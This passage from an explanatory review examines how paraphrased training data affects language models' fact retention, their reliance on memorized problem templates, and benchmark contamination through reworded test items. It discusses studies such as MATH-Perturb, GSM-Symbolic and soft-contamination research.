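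Varied data for one fact therefore protected other facts, but made no clear difference to how long the fact itself lasted. If variety simply stored a fact more firmly, that fact should have lasted longer. A possible explanation is that repeating one sentence many times pushes the model towards producing that sentence whatever the question is. When the model could no longer answer any question about a fact, 69 percent of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. Yet it still gave the forgotten statements a much higher probability than before training, keeping a median of 69 percent of the original increase, so much of the apparent forgetting may have been a failure of retrieval.

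The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrasing, because the varied examples also included questions, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge. In a separate test with only recall questions and restatements, the difference between the two grades still fell from 27 to 5 points, so worked consequences aren't essential for using a fact. O'Neill and colleagues also point out that repeated statements moved the weights further, which could itself cause forgetting. Even the varied examples lowered the model's average score on an unrelated set of 100 questions from 81 to 62 percent.

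### Letting a model choose how to study

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) introduces Active Reading, a method in which a language model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as paraphrasing it, making a timeline, writing quiz questions or linking a new fact to a familiar one. The model then carries out each proposal, and the resulting texts become training data. Because the model proposes the study methods, researchers don't have to decide in advance which kinds of rewriting to use.

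The researchers compared this with simpler methods by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on documents that contained the answers to two sets of questions. One set covers obscure facts in Wikipedia, and the other covers information in companies' financial filings. Each rewriting method produced about 4 billion words. The results are in percent.

| Training text | Obscure facts | Financial filings |
|---|---|---|
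| None | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| None, but the documents are in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 |

Paraphrases were better than repetition on both sets, but questions and answers helped much more on obscure facts, as in Yandex's test with encyclopedia pages. Paraphrasing also stopped helping early as the researchers generated more text, while Active Reading was still improving results at 4 billion words. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model soon runs out of ways to reword the same document.

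Active Reading combines so many kinds of text that the comparison can't show which ones matter. Quiz questions probably help with a test made of questions, for the reasons Jang and colleagues found. But they can't account for the whole advantage, because a model trained only on questions and answers scored 15 points lower than Active Reading on obscure facts and 22 points lower on financial filings. Adding separate sets of paraphrases and questions to the Active Reading texts raised scores on obscure facts by about 3 points and lowered scores on financial filings by about 2.

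## Memorized problem templates

A model can memorize templates as well as facts. A template ties a type of problem to one way of solving it. The template for the draining tank has slots for the volume and the outflow, and the solution is to divide the volume by the outflow.

A template is more useful than a memorized sentence because it works with any wording and any numbers. But unlike a general method, it doesn't include a check that the solution fits the problem, so the hypothetical template learner still divides 60 by 4 when a tap is open.

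Let $c(x)=1$ if problem $x$ has the features a model uses to recognize the problem type, and let $v(x)=1$ if the usual solution is valid for it. A model that has learned only the template applies the usual solution whenever $c(x)=1$, so it fails when $c(x)=1$ but $v(x)=0$, as in the tap example. Paraphrases of ordinary tank problems all have $v(x)=1$, so training on them can't correct this error.

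Paraphrases might even strengthen the template. Suppose a training set contains 99 ordinary tank problems and one with a tap. If a developer adds nine paraphrases of each ordinary problem, the share of problems with a tap falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 991. The model also sees the usual solution after many more phrasings, so more wordings may trigger it. Paraphrasing the tap problem too would keep the share at 1 in 100, but it wouldn't add new exceptions, such as a tap that fills the tank faster than it drains.

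### Sentence structure as a cue

Paraphrases should help when a feature of the surface form triggers the response. In one experiment, Shaib and colleagues gave each type of fact its own sentence structure, and the models learned to treat that structure as a cue to the subject matter. When the researchers reworded the requests with a new structure, accuracy fell from 94 to 84 percent for the largest model and from 93 to 53 percent for the smallest.

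Shaib and colleagues also looked for this cue in models they had not trained on their artificial data. OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters classified the sentiment of tweets correctly 85 percent of the time when the prompt kept the task's usual sentence structure and replaced some words with synonyms, but only 48 percent of the time when the prompt used another task's structure. Part of this drop could be because a prompt borrowed from another task may also be less clear. The drop was smaller for Llama 4 Maverick on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where it scored 84 and 81 percent.

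The researchers recommend varying the sentence structure within each subject, which paraphrase augmentation can do. But rewording can't remove cues in the content, such as the draining tank itself.

### Hard problems with one small change

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, tested whether models notice that a familiar solution no longer works. They started with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark based on American high-school competitions. Twelve PhD students wrote two variants of each problem, changing as little text as possible. Both variants have the original method as their reference point: it still works on the simple variant, though the answer is new, but fails on the hard one. The table shows how some models from early 2025 scored, in percent.

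| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard variants. That alone is weak evidence of memorized templates, because the hard variants also require more difficult mathematics. A model that always checked its method would probably do worse on them too.

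Huang and colleagues therefore examined problems where a model had solved the original or the simple variant but failed the hard one, and compared its wrong solution with its solutions to the easier versions. They attributed an error to memorization if the wrong solution treated an original condition as still true, used the original technique without checking whether it fit, or answered the original question instead of the new one. After inspecting 20 errors by hand, they estimated that memorization accounted for 40 percent of the errors for o1-mini and 25 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The remaining errors included calculation mistakes, missed cases and gaps in knowledge. These estimates depend on a small sample and on the researchers' judgement.

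The models were not simply repeating old solutions. For most models, fewer than 10 percent of the wrong answers to hard variants matched the original problem's answer, and the highest share was 16 percent. Even when the answers matched, the solution text was almost always different.

### Three presenters at a round table

In one of the original problems, ten people sit around a table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three are sitting in consecutive seats. There are $\binom{10}{3}=120$ ways to choose three people. Ten of these choices are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the answer is $10/120=1/12$.

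In the hard variant, the three people present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the second presenter sits next to both the first and the third. There are $10\times 9\times 8=720$ ordered choices. Any of the ten people can be second, and that person's two neighbours can be first and third in either order, which gives 20 successful choices. The probability is therefore $20/720=1/36$.

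Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12. It correctly reasoned that all three must sit consecutively, but then treated that condition as sufficient. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attributed 30 percent of the mistakes to this error. The model could evidently solve the new problem, so the familiar one interfered only some of the time.

Another of their examples is less clearly a misapplied technique. The original problem asks for all integers that satisfy an equation, while the variant changes the equation and asks for only the smallest. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but listed both solutions, 10 and 13, as the original problem would have required, when the answer was 10. Huang and colleagues count this as memorization too, so their totals may overstate the share of errors that come from misapplied techniques.

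### Showing the original solution

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This raised GPT-4o's score from 62 to 77 percent on the simple variants but only from 39 to 43 percent on the hard ones. o1-mini's score on the hard variants stayed at 78.5 percent, because 24 answers went from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong. The researchers conclude that the original solution provides useful mathematics but also misleads models that overlook the change.

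The second half of that conclusion is less certain. The comparison has no retest baseline, and o1-mini's answers vary from run to run, so some of the 24 right answers would probably have turned wrong anyway. Huang and colleagues also tried giving models a random solved problem from the same branch of mathematics. On the hard variants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49 percent with the original solution and 41 percent with the random one. Fourteen of the 15 models compared did better on the hard variants with the original solution, so its benefits usually outweighed any harm.

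### How newer models do

MATH no longer distinguishes the best models well. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 96.4 percent and GPT-5 at 96.0 percent on a 500-problem version in January 2026. No public scores seem to exist for 2026 models on the hard variants. High scores on MATH don't show that a model can solve those variants equally well, since o1-mini scored 94 percent on the original problems and still lost 16 points on the hard variants.

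*RIDE* (2025) rewrote competition problems to make them harder and tested 23 models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4. On average, models lost about 22 percent of their original score, and proprietary models generally lost less. So newer models also do worse on altered problems, but here too the drop could come from misapplied templates, greater difficulty, or both.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about smaller open models. It studies a competition to predict which correct answers would survive changes to the problem. The changes included rewording, typos and adding a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so that a model should report that there is no solution. On olympiad problems, the contradictory premise usually hurt accuracy most, and changes to the surface form were rarely decisive. This breakdown comes from only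 seven problems.

A larger test used 164 competition problems with added contradictions. The 7-billion-parameter model Skywork-OR1-Math did not flag a contradiction in any of its 274 attempts, and in 44 percent of them it gave the answer to the original problem. This resembles the template learner's behaviour, although a model trained only on solvable problems may also have learned to always produce an answer.

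### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, an earlier study that received far more attention, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school math word problems from the benchmark GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions. The researchers concluded that language models match patterns and do not reason formally.

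The statistical evidence for a drop in performance was weak. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested each model separately and found that only three did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better. Combining models from different families gave some evidence of a general decline.

That analysis also found that the new problems could be harder. One original problem involves 62 toys, but its fill-in form uses a number between 100 and 500. For one small model, the larger numbers would lower the estimated chance of getting all the sums right from 86.6 to 82.1 percent. The model's overall drop was 5.9 points, so calculation errors could account for much of it if the other problems are similar. People also make more mistakes with larger numbers, even when they understand the problem.

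Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 open models and accounted for the dependence between the 50 versions of each problem. Only eight models showed a significant change. The numbers in the new versions were larger overall, which explained half of the significant changes. For five of the eight models, the effect was not significant in any of four other prompt formats.

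Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that were meant to be irrelevant, and here accuracy fell by a large and significant amount for every model. GPT-4o fell from 94.9 to 63.0 percent. But *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) suggests that many such clauses are ambiguous. Because the original clauses were never public, this replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones, of which GPT-5.5 classified only 117 as irrelevant. GPT-4o and two newer Claude models showed a drop similar to the original one when tested with all the new clauses, but lost 0 to 2 points when tested with just the irrelevant ones.

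GPT-4o was the same version as in 2024, so progress in models can't explain its improvement. The filter could, because a language model selected the clauses and may have kept those that language models easily ignore.

Even numbers that clearly have nothing to do with the problem lower small models' accuracy. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, inserted a sentence from an unrelated problem into each GSM8K question. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters fell from 64 to 47 percent, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell only from 97.4 to 95.7 percent.

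In the same study, researchers deleted the final question from each problem, and models still gave the expected answer 20 to 40 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that the models memorized problem templates. But a person could also guess the missing question in their example, where a man buys a house, pays for repairs and raises its value, and the question asks for his profit.

### What rephrased training problems taught

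*MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to improve language models' math ability by rewording questions. It rephrased problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, wrote additional solutions, and reversed some problems so that a known number became the unknown. Models trained on this data scored higher on both benchmarks.

Huang and colleagues tested a MetaMath model with 13 billion parameters, along with 17 other models. On problems from MATH's training set, it solved 32 percent of the originals but only 7 percent of the simple variants. On problems from the test set, which MetaMath had not used, it solved 5 percent of the originals and 8 percent of the simple variants. None of the other models scored more than 10 points lower on the simple variants of the training problems than on the originals.

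The simple variants keep the original method, so a memorized template would still have worked on them. The MetaMath model seems to have memorized something narrower, such as solutions with particular numbers. Rephrasing didn't prevent this, but we can't tell whether it caused it, because there is no comparison with a model trained on the same data without the rephrased questions.

A model trained on problems with varied numbers can learn a real method and still be unable to find a different one. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on computer-generated problems that all called for the same strategy. The models improved on more complex problems of the same kind, but improved little or not at all when the test required a different strategy.

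In one example, the training problems ask how many five-letter words one can form from a few letters, which a model can solve by listing cases. The test problem asks for the number of words of length $n$ when there are $n-1$ copies of each of three letters. Listing cases is impractical for large $n$, but one can subtract the invalid words from the total. There are $3^n$ words in all, and only the three that repeat a single letter $n$ times need more copies than are available, so the answer is $3^n-3$.

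### Teaching when a rule applies

In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is what models memorize, not memorization itself. They describe an error called premise oversight, in which a model applies a theorem without checking its conditions. For example, they asked models whether the Pythagorean theorem applies to triangles with various angles. The words "right angle" in the question pushed models towards "yes" even when the stated angle was not 90 degrees.

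Their method, Theorem-SFT, extracts theorems from solved problems and trains a model on descriptions of those theorems. Each description covers when the theorem holds, counterexamples where it doesn't, and the role of each object in it. Other examples show how to combine theorems. For the tank, a description might include the fact that volume divided by outflow gives the time to empty only if nothing flows in.

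The table shows scores on MATH 500 in percent. Ordinary fine-tuning used the problems and solutions from which the researchers had extracted the theorems.

| Model | No further training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Theorem-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.4 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.6 | 44.4 | 55.0 |

The gains over the untrained models are substantial, but they don't show that the models learned to check conditions. The two kinds of training text differ in many ways, and these benchmarks don't pair each problem with a minimally edited version that its method no longer solves. Ordinary fine-tuning was also a weak baseline, since it made both Llama models worse.

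A model can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. In one of the paper's examples of success, the model expands $(2x-10)^3$ with $400x$ instead of $600x$, which makes its next equation wrong. It then writes down factors that don't follow from that equation and arrives at the correct roots, 3, 5 and 7. A test of whether models apply rules properly would have to grade the steps as well as the answer.

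### Repeated solutions and fresh ones

A developer can keep a question's wording and vary the worked solution. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, which could already solve about 95 percent of the test problems. One copy of the model trained on 579 problems about eight times each, always with the same solution. Another trained on those problems equally often but saw a different correct solution each time. A third saw 4,480 problems once each.

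All three copies still solved about 95 percent of the test problems after this training. Sheikh then trained them on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 86 percent, while the other two stayed at 95. With a higher learning rate, which means larger weight adjustments at each step, that copy fell to 59 percent and the others again lost nothing. The copy trained on fresh solutions had seen the same few problems, so the repeated text must have caused the weakness.

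Five further training steps on reasoning restored nearly all of the ability, so it hadn't been erased. The large losses occurred when Sheikh kept training the same adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Merging the adapter into the model and starting a new one prevented the loss fully at the lower learning rate and partly at the higher one.

This experiment measures how well a skill survives later training, not whether a model keeps using a method that no longer fits. It still matters for paraphrase augmentation because a developer who rewords each question but reuses one worked solution repeats the solution text many times. Whether reworded questions would protect a model from the damage is unknown, since none of the three copies had them.

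### Pattern matching or missing checks

Researchers who see pattern matching in these results can point to the answer of 1/12 to the round-table problem and to the contradictions that Skywork-OR1-Math ignored. In their view, a system that understood the problem wouldn't use a method that clearly doesn't apply. The opposing argument is that experts use templates too. An engineer who reads about a draining tank also thinks of dividing the volume by the outflow, and saves time by doing so. Unlike the template learner, the engineer notices the tap. If so, the fault is a failure to check whether the template fits the problem, which training might correct.

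*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can set aside a familiar procedure. It changed the rules of arithmetic, for instance by making the plus sign mean multiplication. Models often reverted to ordinary arithmetic when they had to infer the new rule from examples. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters scored 51 percent after 512 examples, but 82 percent when the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples. GPT-5 reached 88 percent from the examples alone. Models can therefore override the familiar procedure, and stronger models do so more often.

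Specialized training may make the default harder to override. When O'Brien and colleagues gave models more examples, a general Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters improved, but the version adapted for mathematics did not. Fine-tuning on some of the altered rules helped little with rules absent from the training data.

AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems. Nobody had a solution to these problems, so no model could have memorized one, which rules out the strongest version of the pattern-matching view. A weaker version is still possible, because a system can build a new proof from familiar techniques by making many attempts and discarding those that fail a check, which the template learner lacks. A model that solves open problems this way might still overlook the tap when it answers a simple question quickly.

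A better test would compare a hard variant of a familiar problem with an equally hard problem that doesn't resemble a familiar one. If models do worse on the variant, the resemblance must be misleading them. The closest existing evidence is Ishraq and colleagues' finding that a small Qwen model was less likely to detect a contradiction in a problem when the text was more predictable to it. The correlation was only 0.26, and among problems of similar length it fell to 0.14, which could be due to chance.

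## Reworded test questions in the training data

A developer who adds paraphrases to a training set may add paraphrases of test questions without noticing, because the usual checks search for shared words. The model's test score then overstates how well it answers new questions. Rewording the test may not expose this, because a model trained on paraphrases may score as well on the reworded questions as on the originals.

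### Why word filters miss paraphrases

An exact duplicate is a training item with the same text as a test item. A semantic duplicate is a training item that is worded differently but whose solution is enough to solve the test item. If the tank problem were in a benchmark, its paraphrase and a Spanish translation would both be semantic duplicates. So would a problem about a 60-tonne pile of gravel that loses 4 tonnes a day, because the same division solves it. A harder training problem also counts if it includes the test item as a special case, as a problem about tanks with any inflow, including zero, would. An easier problem that covers only part of the test item doesn't count.

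Decontamination is the removal of test items from training data. Most developers do it by matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. A typical filter discards any training text that shares a 13-gram with a test item.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, pointed out that a paraphrase easily gets past such a filter. One GSM8K problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and their rewording begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". They reword the rest in the same way. The two versions have the same story and numbers but never share more than four words in a row.

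The researchers had a language model reword entire test sets, trained models on the reworded questions for many passes, and then tested them on the originals. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 rose from 55 to 86 percent on MMLU and from 29 to 95 percent on GSM8K. CodeLlama, a related programming model, rose from 36 to 81 percent on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. Even training on a Chinese translation of MMLU brought Llama 2 to 81 percent on the English test.

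A filter that matched runs of ten words caught none of the reworded questions, partly because the researchers kept rewording each question until such a filter no longer matched it. Their method retrieves the training items most similar to a test question, then uses GPT-4 to judge whether any of them is a rewording. In a small trial, it caught nearly all the English paraphrases. It also found reworded HumanEval tasks in public datasets that weren't built for cheating. Samples from three large collections contained versions of 9 to 19 percent of the tasks. The official MATH training set also contains rewordings of 1.6 percent of the test problems. For example, the training set has a problem on how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 11, and the test set has one on how many are multiples of 11.

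Yang and colleagues reworded every test question, so they had no untouched questions for comparison. The experiment can't distinguish whether their models memorized the answers in a form that survived rewording or became better at that kind of question. The researchers also left open whether a training problem that differs from a test problem only in its names and numbers should count as contamination.

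### Searching a model's training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied training on semantic duplicates of test questions, which they call soft contamination. They first looked for duplicates in the public training data of Olmo 3. They then fine-tuned models on duplicates of half a benchmark and tested them on the other half. The paper appeared in February 2026 and was revised in November.

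The search started with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, and texts with similar content tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. For two embeddings $a$ and $b$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. The researchers embedded all of the data for Olmo 3's later training stages and a 1 percent sample of its pretraining data. They then retrieved the texts most similar to each test item.

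Only 60 to 85 percent of pairs with similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, so the researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge whether solving the training task would also solve the test task. They used its answers to train two smaller models to classify more pairs. To check Gemini, they labelled about 20 pairs of each type by hand and had it judge each pair ten times. On one benchmark, it missed 17 percent of the test items that were special cases of training items, and on the other it missed 30 percent, so the researchers conclude that their counts are probably too low.

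They found at least one duplicate for every item in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the items in a test set from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. The MBPP figure is convincing because the most similar training text was a duplicate for about 90 percent of the items. For Codeforces, the most similar text was a duplicate for only 28 percent, and the 76 percent figure comes from checking 100 candidates per problem.

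In validation, the classifier for Codeforces wrongly accepted 3 of 384 pairs. At that rate, a problem with no duplicates would have about a 54 percent chance of at least one false match among 100 candidates ($1-(381/384)^{100}$). A further round of grading should have removed some of these errors, but its instructions were looser than the definition and required only that the training problem supply an important idea for solving much of the test problem.

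Some of the examples are clear duplicates. One MBPP exercise is to calculate the volume of a sphere, and the training data contain a function that does this in another programming language. Another match is less direct. The exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the matching problem is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, but the model still has to make this conversion.

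Most of the duplicates aren't paraphrases. A language model sorted 2,350 of the pairs by type, and only 10 percent of those from Codeforces and 19 percent of those from MBPP were rewordings in the same language. The largest group, with 63 percent of the Codeforces pairs and 43 percent of the MBPP pairs, had different problem statements but could be solved with the same algorithm. A student would learn something useful by practising on such problems, and few teachers would consider that cheating.

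According to the researchers, standard decontamination methods miss semantic duplicates. Yet most developers still report using filters that match words. Of the nine model releases they surveyed, only Google's Gemini 2.5 release mentions a check based on meaning, and it gives no details.

Some developers have since gone further. *IronLLM* (2026) describes searching fine-tuning data by embedding, then checking the results with a language-model judge and human inspection. But it doesn't count "semantically related but independently constructed examples" as contamination. This rule is defensible, but it would probably leave in many of the Codeforces matches, which have a different problem statement but the same algorithm. The check for pretraining data still relies on word overlap.

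When developers use paraphrase augmentation, the order of steps matters because a word filter can catch an exact copy of a test question before a model rewords it, but probably not afterwards. A copy that the filter misses can become ten paraphrases in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues expect more semantic duplicates in the data of companies that deliberately reword their training text than in Olmo 3's pretraining data, which contain relatively few rewordings.

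### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

The fine-tuning experiments used three benchmarks. MuSR's murder mysteries are long stories in which the model must decide which of two suspects is guilty. The researchers made new versions from the outline of facts behind each story, keeping the culprit and the reasoning needed to identify them. Some versions told the same facts in a new story, and others also changed facts that didn't affect the solution. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 paraphrased the programming exercises and wrote alternative solutions. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house. The researchers shuffled the clues, replaced categories such as colours with others such as shapes, paraphrased the text, or combined these changes.

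They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves. For each benchmark, they also chose a control, a different test in the same general area. They call it shallow generalization if scores rise on unseen items of the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in percent. Where the training text contained no duplicates, a single score covers both halves.

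| Benchmark and training text | Half with duplicates | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: True Detective) | | | |
| No further training | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | 65.3–68.6 | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
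| No further training | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | 48.8 | 48.8 | 53.1 |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| No further training | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrases only | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Shuffled, substituted and paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |

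On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so the model must have learned something that works on any story of this kind, not only the answers to particular mysteries. Perhaps it learned to check each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, since the same program generated all the stories from outlines of such facts.

The two kinds of duplicate differed more sharply on MBPP. Exact duplicates raised accuracy by 17 points on the half the model had trained on and by only 2 on the other half, as expected from memorization. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points on both halves and by nearly 12 points on HumanEval. The HumanEval gain goes beyond shallow generalization. The researchers suggest that their duplicates were rich enough to require some generalization. They note that MBPP scores are noisy, with differences of 6 points between halves that should have scored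 the same.

Paraphrasing the ZebraLogic puzzles made almost no difference, and applying all three changes together lowered accuracy by about 9 points. The cause is unknown. Each automatic rewrite could have damaged a clue, and combining them would have increased the risk. But fine-tuning on similar puzzles that weren't duplicates lowered accuracy even further, to 23 percent, so fine-tuning itself may have disrupted how the model solved these puzzles.

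### A more realistic dose

Developers don't normally train a model mainly on duplicates of a test, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a smaller amount. For an average MBPP item, about 40 percent of the texts they sampled from the most similar 0.1 percent of the training data were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training texts. To match that rate, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. They trained three models on this mixture for up to ten passes, using settings close to those of Olmo 3's developers. For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary data alone and on a mixture with exact duplicates. The table shows accuracy in percent after ten passes.

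| Model | Unseen items: ordinary data | Unseen items: semantic duplicates | Unseen items: exact duplicates | Seen items: semantic duplicates | Seen items: exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 77.6 | 100.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen items by 10 to 11 points in all three models, compared with ordinary data. These gains are statistically significant, but the test accounts only for variation between questions, not between training runs. Scores on unseen items did not differ significantly between semantic and exact duplicates.

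Training on semantic duplicates instead of exact ones greatly reduced memorization of individual mysteries without reducing what carried over to new ones. After training on exact duplicates, the two Qwen models answered nearly all the seen items correctly but scored 25 to 34 points lower on unseen items. With semantic duplicates, the difference was only 3 to 5 points.

It is less clear whether the experiment used a realistic share of duplicates. The rate of 4 in 10,000 is for each test item, so duplicates of 125 items made up 5 percent of the training examples, and the model saw each one ten times. After five passes, Olmo 3 had gained nothing on unseen items. The rate also comes from easy Python exercises (MBPP), whereas the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. In an appendix, the researchers mention only tens to a hundred duplicates per MBPP item across about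 350 million texts. This may count only the pairs that they checked. If it is the full count, the true rate is at most 1 in 3.5 million, and the rate in the experiment was more than a thousand times as high.

The timing of exposure could also matter. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) put copies of the MATH test into the pretraining data of small models. Memorization raised their scores, but later training on fresh data diluted the effect, and fine-tuning could overwrite memorized problems. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so larger ones may retain more. Spiesberger and colleagues added their duplicates during fine-tuning and tested the models right afterwards, when the effect should be strongest.

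### Shallow generalization or ordinary learning

The training stories include no duplicates of the mysteries in the unseen half of MuSR, only other stories from the same generator. The gain on the unseen half therefore measures the benefit of practising on such stories, and freshly generated mysteries unrelated to the test might have worked just as well. The researchers conclude that similarity of topic can't explain the gain, because training on similar texts that weren't duplicates hardly helped. But those texts came from Olmo 3's existing data and probably differed from MuSR in form and in the quality of their solutions. Training on new mysteries with solutions by the same teacher would be a fairer comparison.

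Olmo 3's score on MuSR depended partly on which model taught it. In the main experiment, it learned from reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, which itself solves 92 percent of the mysteries. In a comparison with shorter training, Olmo 3 solved 86 or 87 percent after learning from Claude and 81 to 83 percent after learning from GPT-4.1 mini, which itself solves 84 percent. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from imitating a better reasoner. The same applies to MBPP, where Claude's alternative solutions explained every line of code in comments. Such solutions resemble lessons more than paraphrases, which may be why HumanEval scores rose as well.

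The evidence that the gains stay within one benchmark is also weaker than the MuSR result suggests. True Detective consists of difficult puzzles with four or five possible answers each, so a score of 28 percent is close to guessing. A model could get somewhat better at detective stories without scoring noticeably higher on such a hard test. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which have little to do with logic grids, and ZebraLogic scores didn't rise with reworded puzzles anyway. Scores did rise on HumanEval, the only control that is both similar to its benchmark and easy enough to show an improvement.

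Another problem with the realistic experiment is that the three models started at 50 to 55 percent, when guessing between two suspects gives 50 percent. They had little or no skill at the task, so a stronger model might gain less from the duplicates. Some of the rise could also come from learning to present an answer in the expected form. This is unlikely to explain the result for Olmo 3, because exact duplicates would have taught the form equally well, yet they left its score on unseen items at 51 percent. However, Olmo 3's score after training on ordinary data fell from 57 to 51 percent between the fifth and tenth passes, and semantic duplicates added only 5 points to the higher figure.

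The researchers found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data already contained exact duplicates of about half of the ZebraLogic puzzles. On this benchmark, they were therefore comparing a model that had seen many of the puzzles with the same model after it had seen them again.

In the half-benchmark experiments, the researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small adapter added to the model. A critic could say that such a small adapter can learn only a shallow template. The researchers reply that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, and that any limit applied equally in every condition. The second point supports the comparison between exact and semantic duplicates but not the claim that the gains are shallow, because a shared limit could have prevented broader learning in every condition.

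In these experiments, models trained on varied versions of test items learned something they could apply to new items from the same benchmark, so they had learned more than wording. The MBPP evidence leans towards a general skill, but the MuSR evidence doesn't demonstrate one. Both are limited evidence about paraphrase augmentation, because the MuSR versions were new stories, some with altered facts, and the MBPP versions came with new solutions. Only the ZebraLogic experiment tested paraphrases alone, and the model learned almost nothing from them.

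### Bringing common tasks into training

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a more basic objection, that generalizing to unfamiliar tasks needn't be the goal of AI development. A developer could try to include every common task in the training data. If people want short Python functions and a model has practised every kind, it will serve them well, and it hardly matters to them whether it could have written them without the practice.

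The researchers call this a valid perspective, but they reply that developers should say openly that they are doing it. A test score normally estimates how well a model will do on new questions of the same kind, and the estimate is sound only if the training data don't include the test. They also argue that even perfect coverage of known tasks might not be equivalent in practice to an ability to handle unfamiliar ones. They warn against reading their results as a debunking of language models, because they think rising scores partly reflect shallow gains but the progress isn't illusory.

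*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives some support to both sides. It describes pretraining models on the web pages most similar to a benchmark's training questions. These models matched a strong baseline on ten standard benchmarks with about half as much computation, but their broader abilities were somewhat weaker. When the researchers chose pages to match 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still did as well as the baseline or better on the original ten. Training for many different tasks apparently helps with tasks outside the set. However, the researchers removed test questions by matching n-grams, so some semantic duplicates may have remained.

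The disagreement is partly about what people use a score for. A company that needs an assistant to calculate draining times can be satisfied with a model that has practised thousands of tank problems. If the company treats that model's test score as evidence that it can diagnose an unfamiliar fault in the pipes, it is assuming a general skill that the test may not have measured. The same question arises when developers train a model on scenarios that resemble an alignment test.

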